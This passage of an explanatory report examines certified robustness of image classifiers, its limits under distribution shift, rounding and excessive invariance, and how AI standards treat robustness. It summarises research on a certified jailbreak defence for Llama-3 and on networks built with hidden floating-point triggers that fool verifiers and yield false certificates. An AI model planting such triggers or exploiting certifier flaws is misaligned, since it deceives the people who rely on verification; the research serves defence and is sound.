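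Designers therefore keep every layer's constant at 1. They often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the input without changing its length. Adding a penalty to the training loss pushes the matrices towards this form but doesn't guarantee it. Another method trains an arbitrary matrix θ but uses the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ in the network, where θᵀ is θ flipped across its diagonal. The result is always orthogonal, and for a 2-by-2 matrix it is a rotation.

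Hu and colleagues start with orthogonal matrices and make each training step a small rotation. A short formula approximates a small rotation well, so the method takes little enough computation to use on networks with billions of parameters. After each pass through the data, the program replaces every matrix with the closest orthogonal one so that the small approximation errors don't build up.

Image networks usually also contain convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels using fixed weights. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the picture's edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the picture and perhaps reverses its sign. Their network therefore shifts some of its features by one pixel and uses orthogonal matrices to mix them with the others. It also replaces ReLU with the absolute value for three quarters of the features.

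No theorem shows that such strict limits must reduce accuracy when the classes are well separated. If real stop signs and other objects are always at least 2r apart, the earlier rule that copies the label of the closest real object has a score with L = 1. The score is half the difference between the distance to the nearest other object and the distance to the nearest stop sign. It is at least r for every stop sign and at most −r for every other object, so it certifies a radius of r with perfect accuracy. Brau and colleagues report a proof that certain networks with L = 1 can approximate any single score of this kind as closely as desired on a bounded set of inputs, but the proof doesn't provide a way to train them.

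If two objects from different classes are less than 2r apart, no classifier can classify every object correctly and also certify radius r everywhere, because the certified regions around those two objects would overlap.

### Current results

Certified accuracy still falls quickly as the radius grows. The table compares Hu and colleagues' strongest networks with the 2019 smoothing results. Their CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters, and their ImageNet networks have two billion.

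| Design | Pictures | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Lipschitz, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| Lipschitz, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Lipschitz, 2026 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Lipschitz, 2026 | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
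| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 2 | 57% | 19% |

In 2019, smoothing already certified a larger share of ImageNet pictures at radius 1 than the best Lipschitz network does now. Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 pictures, but the uncertainty of about four percentage points is much smaller than the difference. Later smoothing methods have improved on these figures. The Lipschitz network gives an exact certificate in one run, while smoothing needs about 100,000 runs to give a statistical one.

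The Lipschitz results also show a trade-off in practice between certified robustness and ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the two radii, and the ordinary accuracy of the one trained for radius 1 is 16 percentage points lower. An older Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10 certifies 49.0% of the pictures at radius 0.42, more than any of the new networks trained without extra data, but its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%.

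Larger networks improve certified accuracy if there is enough training data. On CIFAR-10, increasing a network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised its ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding images generated by a diffusion model to the training set raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9%. Training the two-billion-parameter network takes almost 18 minutes per pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

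Comparisons with the verifiers in the previous section depend on which changes matter. In a CIFAR-10 picture, a certificate for radius 0.42 covers changes of up to 1.9/255 to every brightness value at once. The Lipschitz network has such certificates for 55.8% of pictures, while a network trained for changes of 2/255 per value reached a certified accuracy of 66.0%. But a certificate for radius 0.42 also covers a change slightly larger than 2/255 to a single pixel, which a certificate for 2/255 per value doesn't. The verification competition doesn't show which design is better because it doesn't include smoothing or Lipschitz methods, as *Position* (2025) points out.

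A Lipschitz certificate depends on the program calculating L correctly. One common method approaches a matrix's largest stretching factor from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a study that found exploitable errors in the code of a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits for changes of length up to 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on an even larger share. Rounding errors can also make the calculated L too small, and Hu and colleagues train with low-precision numbers to save time. If rounding let each of 32 layers stretch its input by an extra 0.1%, the true L would be 1.03 rather than 1, and the real radius would be about 3% smaller than the certified one.

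### Larger models and language

Most large models are transformers, which rely on attention layers. An attention layer multiplies parts of its input together, so its output, like x², can change faster and faster as the input grows, and no single L covers all inputs. Researchers have built modified attention layers with a finite L, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

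Smoothing doesn't have this problem because it treats the base classifier as a black box. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies it to a large pretrained transformer with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, though the certification experiments use only 250 images. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), certification typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input. If a model takes one second per answer, running it on 100,000 copies one at a time would take about 28 hours.

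For text, the supplier also has to replace the noise, since numbers can't be added to words. One option is to hide words at random. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Llama-3, a language model from Meta. The system keeps the fixed instructions but shows the model only a random selection of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the user's request. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse.

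If an attacker replaces a few tokens, only the votes in which the model sees at least one of them can change. Suppose each vote uses 10 of 100 tokens. If five tokens are replaced, about 42% of the votes include at least one of them, so a label with more than 92% of the votes is certain to keep its majority. If seven are replaced, more than half of the votes include at least one, so even a unanimous label isn't guaranteed to keep its majority. Showing the model fewer tokens per vote would extend the guarantee to more replacements, but it would also make the request harder to understand.

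Cheng and colleagues call their certificate deterministic, but they estimate the vote shares by sampling. Their algorithm's condition for issuing a certificate is also too weak. Suppose a request has ten tokens, the model sees four of them at a time, and 60% of the votes are for refusal. The algorithm certifies this majority against one replaced token. But that token appears in 40% of the votes, and if all of those were for refusal, replacing it could reduce the share for refusal to 20%. A sound rule would require more than 90% of the votes in this example to be for refusal.

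The defence may still be useful. In the experiments, attacks that follow the gradient succeeded 1.2% of the time, down from 84.2%, though other attacks might succeed more often.

Researchers have also applied Lipschitz methods to text. Brau and colleagues describe a classifier that certifies, in a single run, how many edits a text can undergo without changing its label. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* describes the work on certificates for models that generate text rather than labels as limited and early, covering simple cases such as replaced characters.

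## What does a valid certificate leave open?

Suppose a program that reads road signs labels a photograph "stop", and a correct certificate shows that every picture within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 gets the same label. The certificate does not show how the program will do on other photographs, whether the changes caused by real stickers and weather stay within that distance, or whether "stop" is the right label, all of which a car manufacturer needs to know. The guarantee may also fail in the car if the car's computer rounds numbers that the proof treated as exact.

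### An estimate for other photographs

Suppose a supplier draws 1,000 photographs at random from the streets and tries to certify the sign reader's answer for each one. The reader labels 600 of them correctly and with a certificate. Each of those certificates is a proof, but the certified accuracy of 60% is only an estimate of the share of all photographs from those streets that the reader would label correctly and with a certificate.

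The standard error of the 60% estimate is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 57% to 63%, so a rival sign reader that reaches 62% on another 1,000 photographs is not clearly better. Testing 4,000 photographs would halve the interval's width. The supplier must draw the photographs independently and keep them separate from those used to train or choose the classifier.

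### Different streets

The interval applies only to the streets in the test. Suppose that in winter, snow partly covers 20% of the signs, and the sign reader gives a correct, certified answer for only 10% of those. Its certified accuracy then falls to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%, well below the interval. The summer photographs contain no information about its certified accuracy on snow-covered signs.

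The supplier can still calculate a crude bound if it knows what share of future pictures will be unfamiliar. Suppose 90% of future photographs come from the tested streets and 10% from anywhere. If the interval is correct, certified accuracy is between 51% (0.9 × 57%) and 67% (0.9 × 63% + 10%).

Gokavarapu and colleagues try to do better by taking into account how far the new pictures are from the old ones. Their bound concerns the expected loss, a measure of error between 0 and 1, rather than certified accuracy:

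loss on new data ≤ loss on old data + ρ · L.

Here ρ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the old pictures would have to move for their distribution to match the new one. L limits how fast the loss can change as a picture changes, and a program can calculate it from the network's Lipschitz constant. Gokavarapu and colleagues assume that the user knows an upper limit on ρ, and that any given picture has the same label probabilities under both distributions. They note that without the assumption about labels, the bound would need another term, which nobody can estimate from unlabelled new data.

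Even with these assumptions, the bound is wrong. A classifier that answers "stop" whatever it sees has an output that never changes, so L is zero and, by the formula, its loss can't rise. But if stop signs make up 90% of the objects in one city and 10% in another, its error rate rises from 10% in the first city to 90% in the second. The proof mistakenly compares the losses at two pictures as if both had the label probabilities of the first.

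The bound becomes valid if we add ρ/D to its right-hand side and assume that every picture has one true label and that pictures with different labels are always at least D apart. Since the average move is at most ρ, at most a fraction ρ/D of the pictures can end up in another class, and each of those adds at most 1 to the loss.

But the repaired bound is weak for photographs. If an overcast sky lowers each of the 3,072 brightness values of a small colour picture by 0.05, the picture moves a Euclidean distance of about 2.8. If L is above 0.36 or D is below 2.8, the bound then exceeds 1 and is useless.

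Measuring is more promising than predicting. The car can count how many of its pictures get a certificate without needing labels. A sudden drop in that count would suggest that conditions have changed, though a steady count would not show that the answers are still right.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

Ordinary changes to a street scene can have a very large Euclidean length. Suppose the small picture shows a red sign, 20 pixels tall, on a white background. Moving the sign sideways by one pixel changes 80 brightness values from one extreme to the other, a change of length 8.9. A sticker that covers 4 by 4 pixels and shifts each of their brightness values by 0.5 makes a change of length 3.5. Even the overcast sky, at 2.8, is far outside a certificate for radius 0.5. The sign reader may still read the sign correctly after any of these changes, but the certificate does not show that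 it will.

Cullen and three colleagues raise the same concern about rotations and shifts in *Position*, where they argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. They also prove what a certificate covers when the attacker's limit uses a different measure of size. A certificate for Euclidean radius r covers every change whose absolute amounts add up to at most r, but the change it allows to every value at once shrinks as pictures get larger. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and r = 0.5, that change is a third of a brightness step, so the certificate does not cover a change of one step to every value, which nobody would notice.

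*Position* goes too far in concluding that an attacker can negate a certificate by switching to another measure. The theorem shows only where the certificate's coverage ends. It does not show that any change beyond that point alters the answer.

A supplier can choose a perturbation set that fits the problem better. One number describes a rotation, and a few more could describe fog or the direction of sunlight. Verifiers handle small numbers of inputs well, as they did with the computer-generated pictures of a vehicle in the 2026 competition. The proof covers only the pictures that the rotation formula or the generator produces, so someone still has to check that these resemble what a camera would record.

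### When the answer should change

A larger certified radius isn't always better, because a change within the radius may alter what the picture shows. Suppose a distant stop sign in fog fills only nine pixels, and each differs from the surrounding grey by 0.1 in two of its three colour values. Erasing the sign changes 18 values by 0.1 each, a change of length 0.42. A certificate of radius 0.5 for the original photograph therefore also covers the photograph with the sign erased, and guarantees that the sign reader will still output "stop" for it.

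In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) called this failure excessive invariance and demonstrated it on MNIST's handwritten digits. For each image, their program looked for the closest training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations. It then made the original as similar to that image as the perturbation set allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

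With changes of up to 0.4 per brightness value, the program succeeded on 37% of the digits and the researcher on 88%. Changes of this size can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, which leaves little contrast. At 0.5, every picture could become the same uniform grey, so no classifier could have valid certificates for two different digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The certificates were mathematically correct, but they guaranteed that the network would keep its original label even when the change had made that label wrong.

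The problem also occurs with changes of up to 0.3, the size researchers commonly use for MNIST. At that size, the program changed people's answer on 21% of the digits, and the certified training of Melis and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 94%. If both figures hold for the whole test set, at least 15% of its digits have a certificate that covers a picture people would label differently.

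Robust training made this failure more common. On digits that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained against changes of that size never did.

Ordinary test sets hide the problem because they contain only clean examples. Among MNIST digits, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, even after changes of up to 0.4. A network that relies on such clues can get excellent test results, although the number of bright pixels doesn't determine whether a digit is an 8. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on shifted and rotated digits helped, but networks trained this way to withstand large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

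An ideal measure of distance would place every picture closer to all pictures with the same true label than to any picture with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had the measure could store one example of each class and give every new picture the label of the closest example, without ever making a mistake.

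This rules out a perfect measure, but a supplier can still make a useful claim with a perturbation set that omits many harmless changes, as long as no change in the set alters the true label. For large objects in photographs, current certified radii are probably small enough to meet that condition. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took a change of length 19, while certificates for such pictures typically reach radii of 1 or 2. Small, faint objects need more care, as the sign in the fog shows.

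### Certified wrong answers

A certified answer may also be wrong. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports how many answers from six networks are certified and how many are both certified and correct. These two figures give the share of certified answers that are wrong. The last three rows cover particle physics measurements (HIGGS) and two collections of handwritten characters (EMNIST).

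| Data | Wrong, all answers | Answers with a certificate | Wrong, certified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.6% | 95.5% | 0.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.9% | 82.2% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 10.3% |
| HIGGS | 28.1% | 76.8% | 23.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 16.9% | 85.0% | 12.3% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 16.4% | 74.1% | 7.7% |

Certified answers were more reliable than average in all six cases, but the difference varied a lot. On CIFAR-10, they were wrong about a quarter as often as answers in general. On the physics data, almost one certified answer in four was wrong, only slightly better than average. A supplier that wants to treat certificates as a sign of correctness has to measure the difference on its own labelled data.

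An attack can produce a certified wrong answer too. The toy sign reader's threshold is a redness of 54. If a sticker lowers a stop sign's redness from 60 to 50, the classifier answers "something else", with a valid certificate for changes of up to 3. *Position* calls this problem "detection without distinction", because both clean and attacked inputs can have certificates.

The problem arises only if the attacker can make larger changes than the certificate covers. If stickers can change redness by at most 3, an object that now has a redness of 50 started between 47 and 53, and the classifier would have given it the same answer. Likewise, if the certified radius of the picture the camera records is at least as large as the attacker's limit, the attack cannot have changed the answer. *Position* accepts this but points out that the answer may still be wrong for other reasons.

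It also argues that only the absence of a certificate gives users reliable information to act on. That is hard to accept, since a certificate rules out interference by any attacker who stays within its radius. An absent certificate is also poor evidence of an attack, because the CIFAR-10 network in the table has no certificate for 81% of ordinary test pictures.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic with real numbers. Computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so they round the result of each step. In the common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, because the computer can't store 2^24 + 1 and rounds it to 2^24. If the computer does the subtraction before adding 1, the result is 1. The output of a network can therefore depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers.

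Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding error can invalidate a proof of robustness. They found images in the perturbation set that a network labelled differently from the original, although a complete verifier had ruled out any such image. Rounding errors also differed between routines for the same calculation, so a counterexample for one computer set-up might not work on another.

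Rounding can also make a certified radius too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for damaging changes just inside the calculated radius. Against an ordinary MNIST network, they succeeded up to 15% of the time when they measured the length of each change with standard software. They still succeeded sometimes, though less often, when they used a strict upper limit on that length. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error depends on the data and the network, and some of their attacks worked even after they had subtracted 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards, so that the calculated range always contains the true value.

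Rounding may matter little in practice for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray examined a certifier that does its own calculations exactly but assumes that the network does too. On three normally trained image classifiers, a search found false certificates only for radii between about 4 × 10^(−8) and 2 × 10^(−6). It found none for any test image at the radii researchers normally use.

A malicious supplier can make the errors much larger. Murray altered the networks so that large numbers cancelled out in exact arithmetic but left substantial rounding errors on a computer. The altered MNIST network was still 98.3% accurate, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures. At least 24 of these certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

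Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with a hidden trigger that responds to how the computer does the calculations rather than to the picture. The same network got either 98.11% or 0.11% of the test pictures right, depending on the precision or order of the calculations. In one set-up, processing ten pictures at a time instead of one caused the failure. Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, and each missed the trigger in at least two of the networks.

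They also prove that verifiers based on interval arithmetic can miss possible results when the order of additions may vary. If the order, precision and rounding rules are fixed, and the verifier follows them exactly, its bounds are valid for the network as it runs. Many graphics processors don't have a fixed order, because they divide the work among parallel units that may finish at different times. The manufacturer may therefore have to give up some speed to get a system it can verify. Jia and Rinard mention another option, a quantised network, which can avoid floating-point arithmetic.

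Murray's remedy keeps the usual Lipschitz check but requires a larger margin. The margin between the top two scores must exceed L · ε + E, where L limits how fast the margin can change, ε is the radius, and E bounds the total effect of rounding anywhere within that radius. This check rejected all the known false certificates and takes a few milliseconds per picture.

The stricter check lowers certified accuracy only from 95.4% to 95.2% on MNIST, but from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10. Measuring part of the rounding error with a more precise copy of the network raises the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%. The check certifies nothing for networks that run in a 16-bit format. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof, but the certifier is ordinary Python code without such a proof.

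### What users may expect

*Position* raises the broader concern that people will expect too much from a method with "certified" in its name and inventors who promise a guarantee. A company that believes its model is immune to attack may not bother with other protections. Cullen and colleagues fear that certificates could then provide more "security theater" than security.

They also find that buyers have little basis for choosing between methods. Researchers rarely compare the computing resources that different kinds of certificate need. The comparison is hard because a supplier can spread the many runs of randomised smoothing over many machines, while methods that propagate bounds may need only one pass but a lot of memory. A radius is also hard to interpret on its own. There may be no other real picture within a distance of 2 of a given picture, or every other picture in the collection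 may be that close.

Certificates may even help an attacker, who can skip all changes smaller than the certified radius and search only larger ones. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check a supplier's claims. Hiding the certificates also does little to stop an attacker who has a copy of the network and can calculate them.

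*Position* considers the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates improve security, but they think it very likely that people will misunderstand certificates and become complacent. They have no measurements of how engineers or customers react, and they call for research on this. The danger is plausible, but their paper doesn't show how common it is.

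The reply is stronger than they suggest, because a validly certified answer is safe from every new attack within the perturbation set, unlike the defences that later attacks broke. If users misunderstand a certificate, the supplier can state which changes it covers, what share of pictures have a certificate and where those pictures came from.

### Which gaps can be closed

No improvement in certification methods can make a certificate prove that an answer is correct. A program calculates the certificate from the network and the picture, so it issues the same certificate whether a red octagon in the picture is a real stop sign or an advertisement that looks exactly like one. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer while the system is running, and that no current approach comes close to this.

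Distribution shift sets a similar limit. Two cities may be equally consistent with all the test data, even though the sign reader works well in one and badly in the other. The supplier has to make an assumption about the new city or collect data there. The theorem about measures of distance is less of an obstacle, because a supplier can do without a perfect measure and still prove something about rotations, fog or small changes in brightness. However, the proof won't cover kinds of change that nobody thought of.

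Rounding is largely an engineering problem. The manufacturer can fix the order and precision of the calculations and use a certifier that takes them into account, though this somewhat reduces speed or certified accuracy. If it later installs a different processor or starts handling several pictures at once, it has to check that the old certificates still apply.

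## How far should the theorems change standards and engineering guidelines?

A company that builds a sign reader usually takes its checks from a law or a standard. The main laws and standards on robustness require little that the theorems rule out. Their weaknesses are mostly vague wording and loose statistics. The theorems matter more for promises that suppliers make voluntarily, especially about retraining.

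### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* contains the AI Act's rule on robustness, as it stood before the 2026 amendments. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Suppliers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to declare robustness figures. It treats inputs designed to cause a mistake as a cybersecurity issue and requires countermeasures against them "where appropriate".

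The article doesn't require proof or mention theoretical limits. It hardly needs to mention them, since a duty to be as resilient as possible can't require the impossible. "Perform consistently" refers to levels of accuracy and robustness, and two versions of a sign reader can have the same levels while disagreeing about a few faded signs. The article therefore doesn't require every retraining to produce the same classifier, which the Copenhagen theorem rules out as a general guarantee.

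The EU AI Act's wording on robustness gives suppliers little idea of what to measure. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to connect the law's terms with those of machine-learning research. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which changes the system must withstand and where it will operate. Unless these are specified first, one supplier could call its sign reader robust because random noise rarely changes the answer, while another could do so because its reader withstood stickers designed to fool it.

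Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap. The law presumes that a supplier meets a requirement if it follows the corresponding harmonised standard, which is one that the EU requested and published in its Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), is about how a supplier organises and documents its work. The delay is one reason a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

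The robustness standard is at an early stage. In 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry at the German standards body, combined accuracy and robustness in one part of a planned standard. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg overview from July, lists parts on logging, transparency and human oversight but none on robustness. DIN began a separate robustness project on 4 August 2026. In the meantime, the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA offers a non-binding guide. A draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is further along and went to national members for comment in May. Its scope includes adversarial examples, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*.

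Even a finished robustness standard may not specify how to measure robustness for every AI system. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that doing so may be impossible. The centre wants general requirements on how suppliers choose their measures and under what conditions they test. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes adding more specific layers to such requirements, because a supplier has to know which tests suit its system.

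All this would affect carmakers only indirectly. The Commission's draft guidelines treat lane-assistance systems as safety components, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). But the Act as adopted in 2024 leaves cars and aircraft to their own laws, and requires only that future rules under those laws take into account requirements such as those in Article 15.

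### The international standard on robustness

ISO/IEC 24029 deals specifically with neural networks. Part 2, a method for using formal verification (ISO/IEC, 2023), distinguishes between demonstrating robustness with statistics and proving it, which "requires some form of formal analysis". The supplier describes the network and the requirement mathematically and runs a verifier. The outcome is a proof, a counterexample or "an inconclusive result", which allows for verifiers that run out of time or whose bounds are too loose.

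Part 2 also distinguishes local properties, which concern changes to one test picture, from global ones, which cover every possible input. Global properties are easier to write down when each input value has a meaning, as in an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. They are hard to write down for the pixels of a street scene.

ISO/IEC 24029 defines "stability" as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. An engineer who reads in a press release that stable algorithms are impossible, and then looks up "stability" in the standard, will therefore draw the wrong conclusion. The standard also defines "sensitivity" as the extent to which the output varies when inputs change, but a note adds that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when the input change is informative, which seems backwards.

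A draft of Part 3, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment, covers statistical methods. It requires suppliers to describe the conditions of use and the changes the system should withstand, and to set and justify pass marks before testing. They must test meaningful combinations of changes as well as single ones. If a network keeps learning in service, they must assess each updated version on both old and new data. The draft also calls for checks on a network's arithmetic when it moves to new hardware, which could catch some of the rounding problems that affect certificates.

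The draft acknowledges that statistical methods are "not sound", meaning that they can miss violations. The draft's weak points have little to do with impossibility theorems. In one of its examples, the tester adds random noise to the inputs and may consider the network robust if its performance stays relatively stable. Sutton and colleagues showed that such a test can miss many damaging changes. The draft also gives adversarial testing as an example, and a supplier worried about attackers should choose that instead.

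One of the draft's decision rules is also too lenient. Under this rule, a system counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1%, the true failure rate is 2%, and the supplier runs 20 trials. The system has a 67% chance of passing, because it will get through all 20 without a failure that often. With 100 trials, it still has a 13% chance. ISO/IEC could fix this by requiring the upper end of a confidence interval to be below the threshold. At 95% confidence, the supplier would then need at least 299 trials.

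### American guidance and aviation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a voluntary guide to attacks on machine learning and defences against them. The 2025 edition discusses theoretical limits on robustness. For many tasks, nobody has a learning algorithm that is provably secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power, and NIST describes designing defences as ad hoc and fallible. It identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the approaches that have held up best against altered inputs, and describes the drawbacks of each, but doesn't require any of them.

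The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the two kinds of stability that the Copenhagen announcement mixed up. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, that is, whether small changes in the training data produce large changes in the model. In separate objectives, it asks them to verify that the trained model is stable throughout its intended operating conditions and robust in adverse ones. The paper is guidance rather than law, although EASA proposed formal specifications in November 2025.

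The theorems don't prevent an applicant from meeting EASA's objective on learning algorithms. Global stability would require identical models, while EASA asks only for similar ones. Kim and Barber's result does rule out meeting the objective through a black-box audit with little data, but applicants can instead analyse their own code or use bagging to make the algorithm stable.

The objective on trained models is harder to meet because it covers all the intended operating conditions. Current verifiers can cover them all for a small network with five meaningful inputs. For a network that takes camera images, the applicant would have to combine proofs about individual images with sampling, which leaves some risk of failure. EASA also asks for quantified guarantees of how well performance carries over to new data. For large networks, guarantees calculated from the training data alone are usually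 too loose to be useful, so the applicant would have to rely mostly on a separate test set.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have worked since 2019 on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that mainly covers what developers have to do and document at each stage. They planned the first edition for models that stop learning before they enter service. An aircraft then flies with one fixed classifier, so what a second training run would have produced matters much less.

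### Should the limits come first?

Anders Hansen, a Cambridge mathematician who helped prove several of the theorems about trained networks, thinks practice is far ahead of theory. He told the University of Cambridge that trust has to be the top priority wherever AI systems can do real harm. He wants foundational research to establish which networks an algorithm can compute and which of those are trustworthy. His co-author Matthew Colbrook said it is acceptable for an AI system to make mistakes in some situations, as long as it reports its uncertainty accurately.

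Colbrook argued again for mapping limits in 2026, after a study of systems that change over time, such as oceans. He told the University of Cambridge that people who don't know which problems are unsolvable will waste time and money on them. With Igor Mezić and Alexei Stepanenko, he constructed systems designed to defeat any learning algorithm. For some of these systems, no algorithm has better than a 50/50 chance of success, even with infinite data. They also developed an algorithm with built-in error bounds, which the university says outperformed leading AI models on 40 years of Arctic sea ice data and ran on an ordinary laptop.

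The sea ice result is the best argument for this programme because there the study of failures came with a method that reports its own errors. The theorems are about learning dynamical systems, so the university's suggestion that the work may also explain why chatbots invent facts is an analogy that still needs evidence.

Ivan Tyukin worked with Hansen on the network that has zero error but is unstable on nearly half its data. His more immediate lesson for standards is that perfect test results on ordinary pictures don't show that a network is robust. No standard should accept such results as proof of robustness, and none of the texts above does so outright.

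Trusting a system doesn't require a complete account of the limits. Such an account would show which guarantees are possible for a whole class of problems, but a supplier usually needs evidence about one product, which a tester can examine directly.

Yehudayoff hoped, more modestly, that the work would provide a language for describing weaknesses. He told the University of Copenhagen that a definition of stability must specify how much noise an algorithm has to withstand and how close its output must stay to the original. A standard for sign readers needs both figures too, but the Copenhagen paper can't supply them for stickers because its definitions concern retraining. Even for retraining, the share of signs on which two versions disagree would be more useful to engineers than a requirement that the versions be identical.

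### Is the worst case realistic?

The usual objection is that a theorem about all possible data may reveal little about the data a product will receive. Tim Roughgarden, a computer scientist, argued more generally in a 2019 article on the analysis of algorithms that a worst-case result can predict performance poorly if the bad inputs rarely occur, and that researchers may learn more by describing the inputs that do occur.

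Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues raised the objection for machine learning in 2023, in response to the "no free lunch" theorems. These theorems show that all learning rules do equally well on average over every possible way of labelling the data. Most of those labellings have no pattern. There are 2^100 ways to label 100 signs as "stop" or "something else", but fewer than 2^50 of them, less than one in 10^15, can come from computer programs shorter than 50 bits. Real labels tend to follow patterns, and Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks prefer simple ones.

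Pal et al. and Yang et al. raised much the same objection for altered inputs by showing that robust classifiers can exist when classes occupy small, well-separated regions. The objection is convincing for these inputs because the theorems showing that every classifier is fragile assume data spread through the space of possible images in a way that real photographs almost certainly are not.

It is less convincing for global stability, because training can be unstable even on ordinary data. Suppose ten kinds of temporary sign each make up one in 100,000 of a city's signs, and none of them means "stop". A supplier trains on 100,000 examples using the simple rule from the two-point case, which copies the labels it has seen and answers "stop" for anything new. Each kind has a 37% chance of being absent from a training set, so two training runs agree on all ten kinds only about 0.2% of the time.

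As in the two-point case, ignoring the rarest kinds would only move the problem to slightly more common ones, since a real city probably has signs at every level of rarity. The objectors are still right about average accuracy, because the ten kinds together make up only one sign in 10,000, but that average may not reflect the risk to a driver who passes one of them every day.

Regulators should also take the hidden example in Kim and Barber's proof seriously. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests and fully control pollution only during them. Honest developers have no reason to hide such behaviour, but a conformity assessment also has to work for dishonest ones, so an assessor who can't inspect the code has to allow for the worst case.

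### Rice's theorem and flight software

Engineers have worked under impossibility theorems for decades. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can always determine whether a program will ever divide by zero, a common cause of crashes. If one could, it could also determine whether any program without divisions ever finishes, because adding a division by zero after the last line makes a new program that divides by zero exactly when the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle try every possible state, but for most programs this would take far too long.

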